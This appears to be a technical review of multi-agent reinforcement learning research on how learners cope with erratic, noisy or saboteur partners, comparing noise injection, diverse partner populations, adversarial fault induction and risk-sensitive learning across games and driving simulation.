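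The learner's attitude to risk also matters. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) added noise to a partner's choices in a stag hunt. A risk-averse learner cooperated about 10% of the time, a standard one about 75%, and a risk-seeking one more than 92%. Halving the noise did not help the risk-averse learner, so its caution may matter more than the exact noise level.

### From two players to fifty

In a two-player game, an erratic partner is the learner's only teammate, so working alone may be the best response. In a group of fifty with one erratic agent, the learner should keep cooperating with the other 48. Two-player training can't teach it to distinguish between these situations.

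Tests with more players are still small. Yan and colleagues tried their noise in a three-player football game, where each player acted at random with probability ε during training. Teams of players from separate training runs scored a goal in 49% of attempts, compared with 7% for self-play. In Kang and colleagues' four-agent task, E3T improved on self-play but scored only 131, compared with 990 when its agents played with their own training partners. Four agents can be assigned to four destinations in 24 ways, and a partner that occasionally acts at random still follows the assignment it has learned.

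Larger groups can also handle less noise per partner. If each of 49 partners acts at random with probability 0.1, all of them follow their policies in only 0.6% of steps, so a task that needs everyone at once becomes almost impossible to learn. Reducing that probability to 0.02 produces about as many random actions as one erratic agent would, but the chance that a given partner takes ten random steps in a row is then about one in 10^17.

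## Do varied training partners work better than noisy ones?

A designer can train a learner with many partners that each keep their own habits for a whole game, instead of adding random actions to one partner. In simulations, this usually prepares the learner better for unfamiliar partners than self-play does, but comparisons with noisy training have had mixed results. With people, the noise-based method E3T has twice done better than older methods that use varied partners. Most of the varied partners are orderly, so these results provide little evidence about erratic ones. The main exception is a method from 2021 that includes completely untrained agents among the partners.

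### Partners from every stage of training

Training with a partner population has two stages. The designer first trains or writes the partners and fixes their policies. The learner then plays with one partner at a time, usually picked at random, and adapts to these fixed partners as training raises its average score over all of them. Its final policy is an approximate "best response" to the population.

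In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used this approach in Overcooked and called it fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start, and saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end. They intended the separate runs to supply partners with different conventions, and the earlier versions to supply less skilled partners.

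The learner therefore played about a third of its games with an untrained partner, which acts more or less at random throughout. E3T's partner almost never acts this way for a whole game.

To see how much the earlier versions mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained other learners with fully trained partners only. In some of these populations, the partners' networks also differed in size and memory. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in a 540-step game, over five kitchens:

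| Partner in the test | All three stages | Fully trained only | Fully trained, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Skilled self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |

When trained without the earlier versions, the learner delivered almost no soup with a useless partner. When trained with them, it delivered about three-quarters as many soups with a useless partner as with a skilled one. This training didn't make it worse at playing with skilled partners. It also helped in games with 114 people, who moved much less than most trained agents do.

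The untrained partners in the test were new to the learner but of the same kind it had met in training. A third is also far more than a small minority, and Strouse and colleagues did not test how few untrained partners would be enough.

### When a reward for variety produces noise

Separate training runs don't guarantee variety, because several may settle on the same way of playing. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, trained the partners together and gave them a bonus for variety. The bonus is based on the population's average policy, which gives the probability p that a randomly picked partner would take each action in a given situation. It is proportional to this policy's entropy, a measure of unpredictability:

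entropy = −Σ p × ln p

If one partner always turns left at a junction and another always turns right, their average policy is half left and half right, with an entropy of 0.69. If both toss a coin instead, the average policy and the bonus are the same. The bonus therefore doesn't distinguish varied partners from noisy ones, and only the ordinary reward for making soup encourages the partners to act sensibly.

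Zhao and colleagues' figures suggest that a large bonus can produce a lot of noise. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, raising the weight of the bonus from 0 to 0.04 increased the population's entropy from 0.99 to 1.79, the maximum for six actions. Five partners that each chose a different action without any randomness could reach only 1.61. If the population had five members, like the one in Zhao and colleagues' video, the partners must have been acting partly at random.

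Zhao and colleagues also gave the learner more practice with difficult partners. They ranked the partners from easiest to hardest and picked each with a probability proportional to its rank raised to a power β. In a population of fifty, the hardest partner would appear in 3.9% of games if β is 1 and 7.7% if β is 3, compared with 2% if every partner is equally likely. This gives the learner more incentive to adapt to a rare, difficult partner, as long as it can learn something from that partner.

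### Partners that fail on purpose

Some methods create varied partners by rewarding each new partner for doing well with a copy of itself and badly with the existing partners. The aim is to produce a new convention, such as walking around the kitchen in the opposite direction. But the partner can also earn this reward by detecting whether it is playing with a copy and, if it isn't, standing in the doorway until the game ends.

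In a two-player game, a learner gains little from a partner that makes every action score zero, because the learner can't tell which actions are better. In a group of ten, the learner could still earn reward by working with the other eight, so the same partner might be useful practice in a larger team.

CoMeDi includes a safeguard against deliberate failure, which *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) calls "mixed-play regularization". Teiletche and colleagues explain that the new partner begins a game with an existing partner, and at a random moment a copy of the new partner replaces the existing one. The new partner earns extra reward for what the pair achieves after the switch. If it has blocked the kitchen doorway or hidden the onions, for example, it has to deal with the consequences, so it does better to keep the kitchen workable.

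Test designers take similar precautions. *ZSC-Eval* creates test partners by rewarding particular habits, and it keeps the game's own reward so that they don't sabotage the task. This makes the test fairer, but it also gives every test partner a reason to cooperate, which an erratic partner may not have.

*ZSC-Eval* also points out that partners can behave differently without requiring different skills from the agent they work with. Two cooks who carry onions along different routes may both need someone else to serve the soup. The toolkit therefore chooses test partners by how much the best responses to them differ.

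### Partners written by a language model

Teiletche and colleagues' method, PopGen, uses a language model to describe different ways of playing and then write a program for each one. A second model watches each program play and suggests corrections until the program's behaviour matches its description or the attempts run out. On average, the finished programs followed their descriptions in about two-thirds of the games checked.

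Teiletche and colleagues trained learners with four of these partners in each of four games and compared them with learners from other methods. The test partners were new, and each followed a fixed script. The table shows average team rewards in the cooking game, over five training runs:

| What the test partner does | PopGen | Self-play partners | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
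| Only fills the pot | 36 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Fills the pot and starts it | 341 | 242 | 150 | 113 | 81 |
| Only fetches dishes and serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 141 |
| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 112 |

The zeros occurred when a learner and its partner both only served soup, so nobody filled the pot. Teiletche and colleagues examined 20 self-play agents and found that they mostly carried onions and almost never served, so learners that trained with such agents specialised in serving. Adding earlier versions of the same agents, as fictitious co-play does, didn't help because they did the same job less skilfully. Teiletche and colleagues also used only four self-play runs for fictitious co-play, compared with 32 in the original study, so their population was less likely to include a server.

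PopGen did best with 14 of the 16 test partners across the four games, and CoMeDi did best with the two that served soup. The results varied a lot between training runs, especially in the cooking game. In a separate experiment, Teiletche and colleagues varied the number of different partners in the population from one to eight. With one or two, every learner failed completely with at least one test partner. Scores with the worst test partner rose sharply when the population had three partners, and average scores improved little beyond four.

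In one of the games, which resembles the stag hunt, an agent can catch a rabbit alone for 0.5 points or help to catch a stag for 2. PopGen's learner scored 1.81 with a partner that hunted only stags and 1.38 with one that hunted only rabbits, the best result of any method in each case. An agent trained with varied partners can therefore still learn to cooperate, even if some of them never help with the stag.

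All of these test partners were narrow specialists, and none acted at random. PopGen may also make erratic training partners less likely, because it selects descriptions for quality, including whether a real player might behave that way. Teiletche and colleagues warn that a learner may develop useless habits to compensate for incoherent partners. Strouse and colleagues, however, found that their learner improved with every kind of test partner when a third of its training partners were untrained.

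### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

Agents that always train in one kitchen may memorise a sequence of moves instead of learning how to share the work. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* tests changing the kitchen while keeping the partner a copy of the learner. A program created the kitchens at random from about 10^17 possibilities. The learner trained for 3 billion steps without seeing the five standard kitchens used in the test.

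In those five kitchens, agents trained this way coordinated better with one another across separate runs than agents trained in the same kitchens by fictitious co-play or E3T. In 100 other new kitchens, agents trained by those two methods scored zero. They had trained with varied or noisy partners, but everything else in their training had stayed the same.

The results were different when the agents played with 80 people in two of the standard kitchens. E3T scored highest, followed by the agents trained in many kitchens, and then fictitious co-play. But people rated the agents trained in many kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and bumped into them less often. The researchers suggest that these agents sometimes scored lower because they adapted to people who were playing badly. The same could happen with an erratic partner, whose habits may not be worth adapting to.

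In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchen and the partner. They trained self-play agents in many kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of six of these agents, giving 18 partners. The learner then trained with these partners in many kitchens. It also learned to predict how the kitchen would look after the next step, which depends partly on the partner's next move. Removing this prediction task clearly lowered the learner's scores with unfamiliar agents.

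In games with 73 people, the combined method scored higher than fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy training, CoMeDi and training in many kitchens alone. Zhang and colleagues did not include E3T, so their study doesn't show whether varied or noisy partners work better with people.

They also tested a simpler game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, agents that had trained in many layouts but only with copies of themselves scored about half as much as agents trained with the combined method. Varying the layout evidently didn't stop self-play agents from developing conventions that unfamiliar partners didn't share.

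The amount of variety among the partners doesn't explain the combined method's success. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently each method's partners acted in the same situations in the standard kitchens. The combined method's partners scored 0.30, compared with 0.31 for fictitious co-play, 0.34 for maximum-entropy training and 0.43 for CoMeDi.

### Training for the least favourable mix

A designer also has to decide how often the learner meets each partner. Consider two driving policies, one bold and one careful, with these scores:

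| Policy | With orderly drivers | With erratic drivers | Average if 2% are erratic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| Careful | 90 | 60 | 89.4 | 60 |

Training on the average favours the bold policy unless more than one driver in seven is erratic. If the designer doesn't know the true share, choosing a mix for training amounts to guessing which policy is better.

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, avoid this guess by changing the mix during training. While the learner improves its score, a second process shifts the mix towards the partners with which the learner does worst. Ideally, the learner ends up with the policy whose lowest score with any training partner is as high as possible, which in the driving example is the careful policy.

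The method fails if every policy scores zero with one partner, because the least favourable mix then consists of that partner alone and the learner learns nothing. Villin and colleagues therefore also tried a version based on regret, the difference between the learner's score and the best possible score with the same partner. A hopeless partner causes no regret, so the mix moves away from it. But estimating the best possible score with every partner requires a lot of extra training.

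The first test of these methods was a three-round prisoner's dilemma with nine training partners, including ones that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. The learner trained for the worst case mostly defected. This guaranteed it 3 points, the most anyone can get from a partner that always defects. However, it trained so little with cooperative partners that it didn't learn how to respond to them, and with some partners it scored 9 points less than it could have. The regret version's minimum score with new partners was slightly lower, at 2.8 points, but it never fell more than about 4.4 points short of the best possible score.

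Villin and colleagues then trained agents with ten partners in two cooking games. They tested them with ten new partners of their own and with partners from Melting Pot, a set of tests that places trained agents among unfamiliar ones:

| Training mix | New partners: average | New partners: worst | Melting Pot: average | Melting Pot: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable | 196 | 66 | 274 | 225 |
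| Highest regret | 172 | 65 | 207 | 149 |
| All partners equally often | 151 | 34 | 172 | 106 |
| Copies of the learner only | 117 | 7 | 101 | 29 |

The least favourable mix roughly doubled the worst-partner scores compared with an equal mix, and it also raised the averages. It even raised the average with the original training partners from 210 to 267, although the equal mix is designed to maximise that average. Changing the mix must therefore have helped the agents learn the game itself, perhaps by giving them more practice at whatever they found hardest. This makes it difficult to tell how much of the improvement comes from preparing for bad partners.

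Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new partners that behave similarly to the training partners. The worst-partner score can fall by at most εT²r/2, where ε measures how different the new partners are, T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward for one step. In their three-round prisoner's dilemma, an ε of 0.5 allows a loss of 11.25 points from a guaranteed score of 3, so the guarantee is no use even in a game that short, and it gets weaker as games get longer.

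### Learning to cooperate among random strategies

Preparing for a partner that always defects made Villin and colleagues' learner defect too. Training with a wide range of random partners instead led to cooperation in a Google study, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained small neural networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, each agent tried to maximise only its own score.

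Each learner played half its games with another learner and half with a randomly chosen fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Weis and colleagues drew each probability uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so these partners are both varied and noisy. On average, they make the less likely of their two moves a quarter of the time, but their probabilities stay the same throughout the game.

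The learners ended up cooperating with one another when their training partners included fixed strategies, and defecting when they didn't. They also defected when Weis and colleagues kept the fixed strategies but told the learners at the start of each game who their partner was.

In Weis and colleagues' explanation of these results, a learner that doesn't know its partner has to work out the partner's strategy during the game and adjust to it. This makes it vulnerable to extortion, in which the other player responds so that the learner gains by cooperating more, but takes a larger share of the points itself. When both players try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforces the change. A learner that already knows its partner doesn't need to adjust during the game, so this process never starts.

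To check the second step, Weis and colleagues fixed the policy of a learner that had trained only with random strategies, and trained a new agent against it. With one learning algorithm, the new agent earned about 1.25 points a round, compared with 1 point each for mutual cooperation. They then trained pairs of extorting agents against each other. Pairs using either of the study's two algorithms moved towards cooperation, but some using the first algorithm later went back to defecting. With the full mixture of partners, learners using either algorithm ended up cooperating.

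Training with erratic partners doesn't always teach an agent to distrust everyone. Partway through training, the learners already defected much more against fixed strategies that didn't reward cooperation, while starting to cooperate with one another. They could do this because a game of 100 rounds gives them time to find out what kind of partner they have, whereas a merging car has only a few seconds. The random strategies also made up half of all partners, and Weis and colleagues did not test whether a small minority would have the same effect.

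### Unfamiliar agents in larger groups

Almost all of these experiments involve two players, but Melting Pot's test procedure also allows larger groups. A tester fills some places with copies of the trained agent and the rest with unfamiliar agents, whose policies stay fixed. Either kind can be in the minority. The score is the average reward of the trained copies only. In games where each player has its own reward, the score therefore excludes the unfamiliar agents' poor results and shows how much those agents affect the trained copies.

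Villin and colleagues used only Melting Pot's two-player cooking games, so their results don't show how a trained majority copes with one erratic member. In their tests, some extensively trained agents did badly with unfamiliar partners. Three agents that Melting Pot's creators had trained in populations averaged between 79 and 102 points, compared with 61 for an agent that acted at random. Those three had trained for 25 times as many steps as Villin and colleagues' own agents, although in a slightly different setting.

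Giving every possible group equal weight would also put little weight on groups with only a few unfamiliar agents. In a seven-player game with ten unfamiliar policies to choose from, 8,008 different groups include at least one trained agent. Only ten of these groups, or about 0.1%, have six trained agents and one unfamiliar one, while 5,005 have one trained agent and six unfamiliar ones.

Training for the least favourable mix may not correct this, because it concentrates on the hardest groups, which will often contain many unfamiliar agents. A learner could then become good at handling those groups without learning to keep cooperating with five reliable teammates when the sixth is erratic. To prepare it for that situation, the designer would have to first choose the number of unfamiliar agents in each group, giving groups with just one a fixed share of the training, and then choose which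 agents they are.

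## Does training against simulated faults and saboteurs help, and what does it cost?

Teams that train with simulated faults or saboteurs usually cope better with bad teammates than ordinary teams do. In studies that also tested these teams with everyone behaving well, the best methods lost little performance. But most of the teams have only three to eight members, and the gains may shrink as one bad agent becomes a smaller part of the team. Caution can also do harm in tasks like the stag hunt, where an agent can protect itself by giving up on cooperation.

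### Training with a share of saboteurs

Two older studies come closest to the ideal experiment, which would vary the share of bad agents separately in training and in testing. In *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) trained teams with a fixed share of saboteurs in a simulated production plant. If three agents in a team of ten may be hostile, each agent could face 84 different groups of saboteurs, too many to train separately. They instead trained one reliable and one hostile version of each agent, or 20 policies for a team of ten, and mixed them at random in every episode. Only the saboteurs could tell who was on which side.

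This made the teams more resilient, but the designer had to choose the share of saboteurs in advance. In *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) point out that the right share is rarely known and a team trained at one share may respond badly to another. If the share is too large, the task may also become too hard for the reliable agents to learn anything useful. Their method, RADAR, alternates between improving the reliable agents and improving the saboteurs, and draws a new share at random for each phase.

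They then tested each team in three ways: intact, with half its members replaced by competent strangers, and with varying shares of the team replaced by saboteurs. The strangers and saboteurs came from separate training runs, so the teams had never met them. In two simulated tasks, RADAR had better worst-case results than other leading methods when the number of saboteurs varied.

This covers much of the ideal experiment, but all the bad agents were hostile, and small minorities were rare in training. As published, the algorithm multiplies a random share by the team size and rounds up to get the number of saboteurs. In a team of ten, every number from one to ten is then equally likely, so only a tenth of the phases have a single saboteur and almost none have zero. In a team of fifty, only 2% of phases would have just one.

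### Choosing when an agent fails

The same fault can be harmless or disastrous depending on when it happens. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces MARTA, a method that adds two learners to the team's training. The Switcher chooses which agent fails and when, and the Adversary controls what the failing agent does.

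At each step, every agent's policy proposes an action. Given the whole situation, the Switcher either leaves the team alone or picks one agent, whose action the Adversary replaces. In some runs the Adversary acts at random, and in others it learns to do as much harm as possible. The team learns to raise its reward despite the faults, and the Switcher learns to lower that reward.

The Switcher also loses a fixed number of points for each fault it causes. Suppose this penalty is 2 points, and a swerving car loses the team 5 points at a junction but only half a point on an empty road. The Switcher then benefits from causing a swerve only at the junction. Without the penalty, it could cause faults everywhere, and the team might become too cautious. In a variant, the designer sets a maximum number of faults instead of a penalty.

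In a simulated road network called Traffic Junction, the Switcher concentrated its faults at intersections, entrances and exits. When Mguni and colleagues replaced the Switcher with randomly timed faults, the team did much worse in a pursuit task. The timing of faults in training therefore matters as well as the amount, which may be another reason adding random actions to a training partner helps less than newer methods.

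Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to two standard algorithms, QMIX and VDN, and tested them in four domains. In Traffic Junction, cars must avoid collisions. In a foraging game, agents often have to combine their strength to collect food. In SimpleTag, several pursuers try to catch an evader, and the fourth domain consists of StarCraft battles. The table gives average scores with faults present, over three training runs:

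| Task | Agents | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | 4 or 6 | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Foraging | 4 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| SimpleTag | 4 | 395 | 480 | 347 | 420 |
| StarCraft, three marines | 3 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| StarCraft, five mixed units | 5 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| StarCraft, eight marines | 8 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 |

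MARTA improved every score. In StarCraft, the gain was over 100% with three units, 21 to 25% with five and about 10% with eight. Mguni and colleagues note that one failure does more damage in a small team, so preparing for it helps more. If the pattern continued, the benefit in a team of fifty with one faulty agent might be small. However, the battles also differed in their units and in how often faults occurred, and with only three training runs, much of the difference could be due to chance.

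The largest percentage gains also start from very low scores. If these battles use StarCraft's usual scale, on which a score of about 20 is a clear win, a team that improves from 2.6 to 5.6 is probably still losing most of its games.

The table doesn't separate random faults from worst-case ones, so it doesn't show how much the method helps with agents that merely malfunction. The faults were also intermittent. In the tests, a fault occurred at each step with a probability between 0.1 and 0.6, depending on the task. In training, the settings that Mguni and colleagues tried would make a fault last one or two steps on average, unless the Switcher picked the same agent again. Li and colleagues' 2025 comparison of slight and larger disturbances suggested that an agent that stays broken for a whole episode is a different problem.

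### Working out who is faulty

In their Bayesian-game study of Byzantine agents, Li and colleagues train agents to handle faults that last a whole episode. Each agent keeps a running estimate, or belief, of how likely each teammate is to be the faulty one. The agent's policy takes this belief as an input, so the agent can cooperate with teammates it trusts and guard against one it suspects.

Suppose an agent can do a job alone or with one of two partners, A and B, one of which is faulty. The job earns 10 points with the reliable partner, 0 with the faulty one, and 6 alone. If the agent doesn't know which partner is faulty, it should work alone, because picking a partner at random earns only 5 points on average. If it becomes 90% sure that A is faulty, it should work with B, which earns 9 on average. A policy without beliefs about which partner is faulty has to use the same compromise in both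 cases.

During training, the designer knows which agent is faulty and can use this to correct the network that produces the beliefs, but in use the network receives only its own agent's observations and actions. The faulty agent is a saboteur that learns faster than the team, so the team always trains against something close to the most harmful behaviour possible.

Li and colleagues prove that a team with ideal beliefs eventually does at least as well against the worst saboteur as a team without such beliefs. This holds only once the beliefs have settled on the truth, and a crash may happen before then. The agents must also have considered the actual situation possible from the start, so a team that always trains with one faulty member may be unprepared for two.

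The tests used a simple matrix game, a foraging game and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. A saboteur replaced each agent in turn. The teams with beliefs earned close to the highest reward possible under attack, and about as much as teams told who the saboteur was.

A similar team without beliefs was easier to mislead in StarCraft. In one battle, the saboteur moved forward and two marines at half health fell back, apparently because they expected it to shield them. This exposed a weaker teammate, which the enemy quickly killed. The team with beliefs protected its weak marines and concentrated fire on one enemy at a time.

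Li and colleagues trained the teams only with saboteurs, but also tested them with a teammate that acted at random, corrupted observations, and saboteurs trained against other methods. Averaged over all the tests, the belief method scored about 25% higher than the other methods in StarCraft and 6% higher in the other two games. Training with saboteurs can therefore help with other kinds of misbehaviour. However, the faulty agent was a quarter of the team, and the StarCraft battle left three working marines against three enemies, so the rest could still win.

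Mguni and colleagues compared this method with MARTA and found that the two did about equally well when only one particular agent could fail. MARTA did better when any agent could fail at any step, probably because beliefs built up about one agent are misleading once the fault moves to another. A designer choosing between these methods therefore needs some idea of whether faults will stay with one agent.

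### Learned and fixed exploiters

Training against a saboteur that adapts might prepare a team better than training against one with a fixed habit. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) tested this with free-riders, which are selfish rather than erratic. At each of 100 steps, six agents each choose whether to claim one unit of a resource or yield it. A lone claimer gets the whole unit. If several claim, a fraction c is wasted and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has the least so far.

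A free-rider that always claims takes everything if the others always yield. If one other agent also claims, each of the two gets (1 − c)/2, where c is the amount lost in the clash. With c at 0.5, the free-rider's gain drops from 1 to 0.25 and the other agent's rises from 0 to 0.25. Contesting the claim therefore benefits the other agent, but it wastes half a unit, so the team should do it only when it faces a free-rider.

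Savcı's agents see how much each agent has collected and how often it has claimed. Some trained with free-riders that always claimed. Others trained with a growing collection of learned exploiters, each of which had practised against the latest version of the team. The table shows how much a lone free-rider then took, as a multiple of its fair share. A value of 1 is fair, and 6 means that it took everything:

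| Waste when agents clash | Fixed exploiter in training, learned one in test | Learned exploiters in training, new learned one in test | Learned exploiters in training, constant claimer in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 2.03 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 70% | 2.06 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 90% | 2.24 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

Agents trained against learned exploiters were much better protected from a new exploiter. These agents also trained for more than twice as many updates, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because agents that trained with four learned exploiters for the shorter time did about as well at the two lower levels of waste.

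The last column is more relevant to faulty agents. A learned exploiter hardly claimed at all in the first three-quarters of an episode, because the others would have punished it, and did most of its claiming near the end. An agent that claims constantly, perhaps because it is broken, doesn't respond to punishment. At 90% waste, the constant claimer took nearly four times its fair share, or about 65% of everything delivered. Training against an intelligent opponent can therefore produce a defence that works mainly by deterrence, which is little use against an agent stuck repeating one action.

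### One free-rider or several

Savcı also trained agents with up to four free-riders and tested them with learned free-riders that worked together. At 90% waste, a lone free-rider took 1.60 times its fair share, two took 1.05 times theirs and three took exactly their fair share. Savcı explains that when more agents claim, the others' restraint leaves less for each of them to take.

Part of this difference comes from the measure, since two free-riders can take at most three times their fair share, while one can take six times. The measure also covers only how the agents share what is left after the waste. If two free-riders claim at every step and clashes waste 90%, the group loses 90% of the resource whatever the others do. Several free-riders can therefore do more damage to the group than one, even though a lone free-rider may be harder to keep to its fair share.

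The results for larger teams are the most relevant to a small erratic minority. Savcı placed agents trained in teams of six into teams of 24 and 48 without further training. At 90% waste, a lone free-rider took 8.9 times its fair share in the team of 24 and 20.2 times in the team of 48, or about 42% of everything delivered. But when free-riders made up one-sixth of the team, the multiple fell from 2.5 in a team of six to 1.5 in a team of 48.

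The trained agents had trouble noticing a single free-rider. Their network combined the behaviour of all the agents into a weighted average, in which one agent in 48 has little effect. They hardly contested the free-rider for about the first 30 steps, while it collected whole units. Savcı added information about who had claimed at the last step and a signal that picks out the most suspicious agent instead of averaging. The free-rider's multiple in the team of 48 fell from 20.2 to 6.9.

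Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable in this game. Even if the others responded after one step, the free-rider would already have a whole unit, and the 99 contested steps, at 90% waste, would yield only 9.9 units for everyone to share. The free-rider would still end up with more than four times its fair share. Early mistakes matter a lot here because the resource is worth much less once agents start fighting over it.

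### When caution makes cooperation look worse

*The Price of Paranoia* examines what happens in the stag hunt when a learner gives extra weight to bad outcomes, a common way to make reinforcement learning more robust. Such a learner might value each action by its average reward minus a penalty for variation:

value = average − β × standard deviation

A larger β makes the learner more cautious. Catching a rabbit gives the same reward whatever the partner does, so it carries no penalty. Hunting the stag, the cooperative choice, is penalized because its reward can be high or low depending on the partner.

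With the earlier payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, an ordinary learner should hunt the stag if its partner fails to help at most 25% of the time. With β at 0.5, that limit drops to 10%, where the average payoff is 3.6, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the value is 3.

The effect is more serious in a larger group. If ten hunters must all help, the ordinary learner can tolerate an erratic share of 3.1%, while the cautious one can tolerate only 1.2%. If 2% of hunters were erratic, hedging against them would therefore end cooperation that ordinary learners could sustain. The approximate formula in *The Price of Paranoia* gives a smaller shift, but it seems to divide by the difference between the stag payoffs one time too many. The direction of the effect is the same either way.

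The remedy it proposes leaves the rewards alone and steadies the learning. The learner keeps a running estimate, p, of how often its partner helps. After each stag hunt, it multiplies the update to its policy by a "trust factor":

trust factor = 1 / (1 + β × p × (1 − p))

Here a larger β means more damping. With β at 1, the factor is 0.8 for a partner that helps half the time and 0.92 for one that helps 90% of the time. Updates after catching a rabbit keep their full size. The damping is meant to keep a partner's occasional failure, which may be only a slip or an experiment, from changing the learner's policy much.

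*The Price of Paranoia* includes a proof that the trust factor makes cooperation worthwhile with less reliable partners, but the result depends on what the learner compares each reward with. If it uses the average reward of its current policy, shrinking the updates after good and bad hunts alike slows its drift towards an action but doesn't change which action it drifts towards. The trust factor favours cooperation if the learner instead compares rewards with a higher past average, for example after a long run of successful hunts. It may therefore work best for getting through a partner's bad spell.

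This patience can also be a mistake, because the damping is strongest for a partner that helps at random half the time, and with the payoffs above, the learner should give up on that partner. For a partner that never helps, p soon approaches zero and the damping disappears.

The experiments are harder to interpret than the argument because they use the risk labels differently. In the noisy stag hunt described earlier, the "risk-seeking" learner damped its updates and cooperated most, while the "risk-averse" learner amplified its updates and rarely cooperated. That experiment therefore supports the remedy but doesn't directly test penalising variable rewards. In another experiment, which reverses the signs, risk-averse learners fell to about 50% cooperation when the partner's noise was 40%, while neutral and risk-seeking learners stayed above 90%. Both experiments had only two players.

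The argument should apply to training with saboteurs too. A learner that expects the worst from its partners will choose a safe alternative to cooperating if it has one. The learner trained on the least favourable mix of partners did this when it mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma. A StarCraft battle offers no such alternative, so preparing for a bad teammate is less likely to turn an agent against cooperation.

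### Losses when every partner behaves well

Li and colleagues' teams with beliefs scored about as well as ordinary MAPPO teams when no agent was faulty. RADAR also stayed competitive with other methods in cooperative tests. Savcı's agents delivered 98% of the resource on average when there was no free-rider, and at least 94% in two other games. These methods may lose so little performance because their agents can respond to what their partners do, so they don't have to be cautious with everyone.

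Savcı's comparisons include much larger losses. Agents trained with SOTO, a method for sharing resources fairly, learned to claim the resource all the time. This stopped a free-rider from taking more than its share, but when clashes wasted 90% of the resource, the group delivered only 10% of it, even without a free-rider. Training against learned exploiters led agents using FEN, another fair-sharing method, to claim constantly too at most levels of waste. At 50% waste, they lost half the resource this way even when no free-rider was present.

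How much performance MARTA loses when there are no faults is unknown, because Mguni and colleagues' main results all come from tests with faults. Those results show that robust training can be slow at first. In Traffic Junction, QMIX with MARTA had a 42% worse total score over training than QMIX alone, although it finished ahead. With VDN, MARTA improved the total by 39%. The trust factor can also lengthen training. The number of episodes its theory allows for grows in proportion to e^β, so raising β from 1 to 3 multiplies that number by about seven.

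Whether robust training is worth a small loss in normal performance depends on how often a group contains an erratic agent. Suppose the training lowers the score by 2 points when every agent behaves well and raises it when at least one is erratic. If 2% of agents are erratic, independently of one another, about 18% of groups of ten contain at least one. The training then raises the average score only if it adds more than about 9 points in those groups. In groups of fifty, 64% contain at least one, and a gain of just over 1 point is enough.

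## Does unruly simulated traffic produce safer driving policies?

The best-known policy trained among unruly simulated drivers rarely causes a crash in simulation. But its designers also gave it far more practice than most other policies get, and they didn't test how much the unruly drivers contributed. Smaller projects that used parts of the same training method had mixed results. Using half an hour of recorded driving and no deliberately unruly drivers, another project got its policy to cause about two-thirds fewer collisions.

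### One network, many kinds of driver

GigaFlow is a traffic simulator that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Up to 150 road users share a map, and each tries to reach its own destination. A single neural network controls all of them, from lorries to pedestrians, and learns from their combined experience. Its training uses no recordings of human driving.

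The drivers differ because each receives its own random reward weights at the start of an episode. Every driver earns 1 point for reaching a waypoint, but the penalties vary. For a collision, the penalty is:

penalty = w + 0.1 × speed

The simulator draws w between 0 and 3, and the speed is in metres per second. In a crash at 10 m/s, the most careful driver loses 4 points and the most reckless loses 1, which it can win back at the next waypoint. Other random weights set the penalties for running a red light, leaving the road, braking harshly and facing the wrong way. Some of the resulting drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a rare few will drive against the traffic.

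Each driver receives its own reward weights as an input, a technique called reward conditioning. Drivers observe the positions, sizes and speeds of up to 20 nearby road users, but not their weights or destinations. A driver approaching a green light therefore can't tell whether the car on the crossing road will stop. The lights are also unreliable, and in a fifth of episodes none of them work.

### A minority that makes mistakes

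A driver with unusual weights still follows them consistently, so it is more like a selfish driver than an error-prone one. GigaFlow adds mistakes separately. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally stop seeing other vehicles, and up to 10% briefly brake hard at arbitrary moments. Between lapses, the usual policy controls these drivers. They get no signal that they are faulty, and other drivers can't predict when they will fail. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a defensive driver that stays safe without other drivers' cooperation.

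The training data excluded the faulty drivers' own experience, presumably because a driver that can't see the cars around it would learn the wrong lesson from hitting them.

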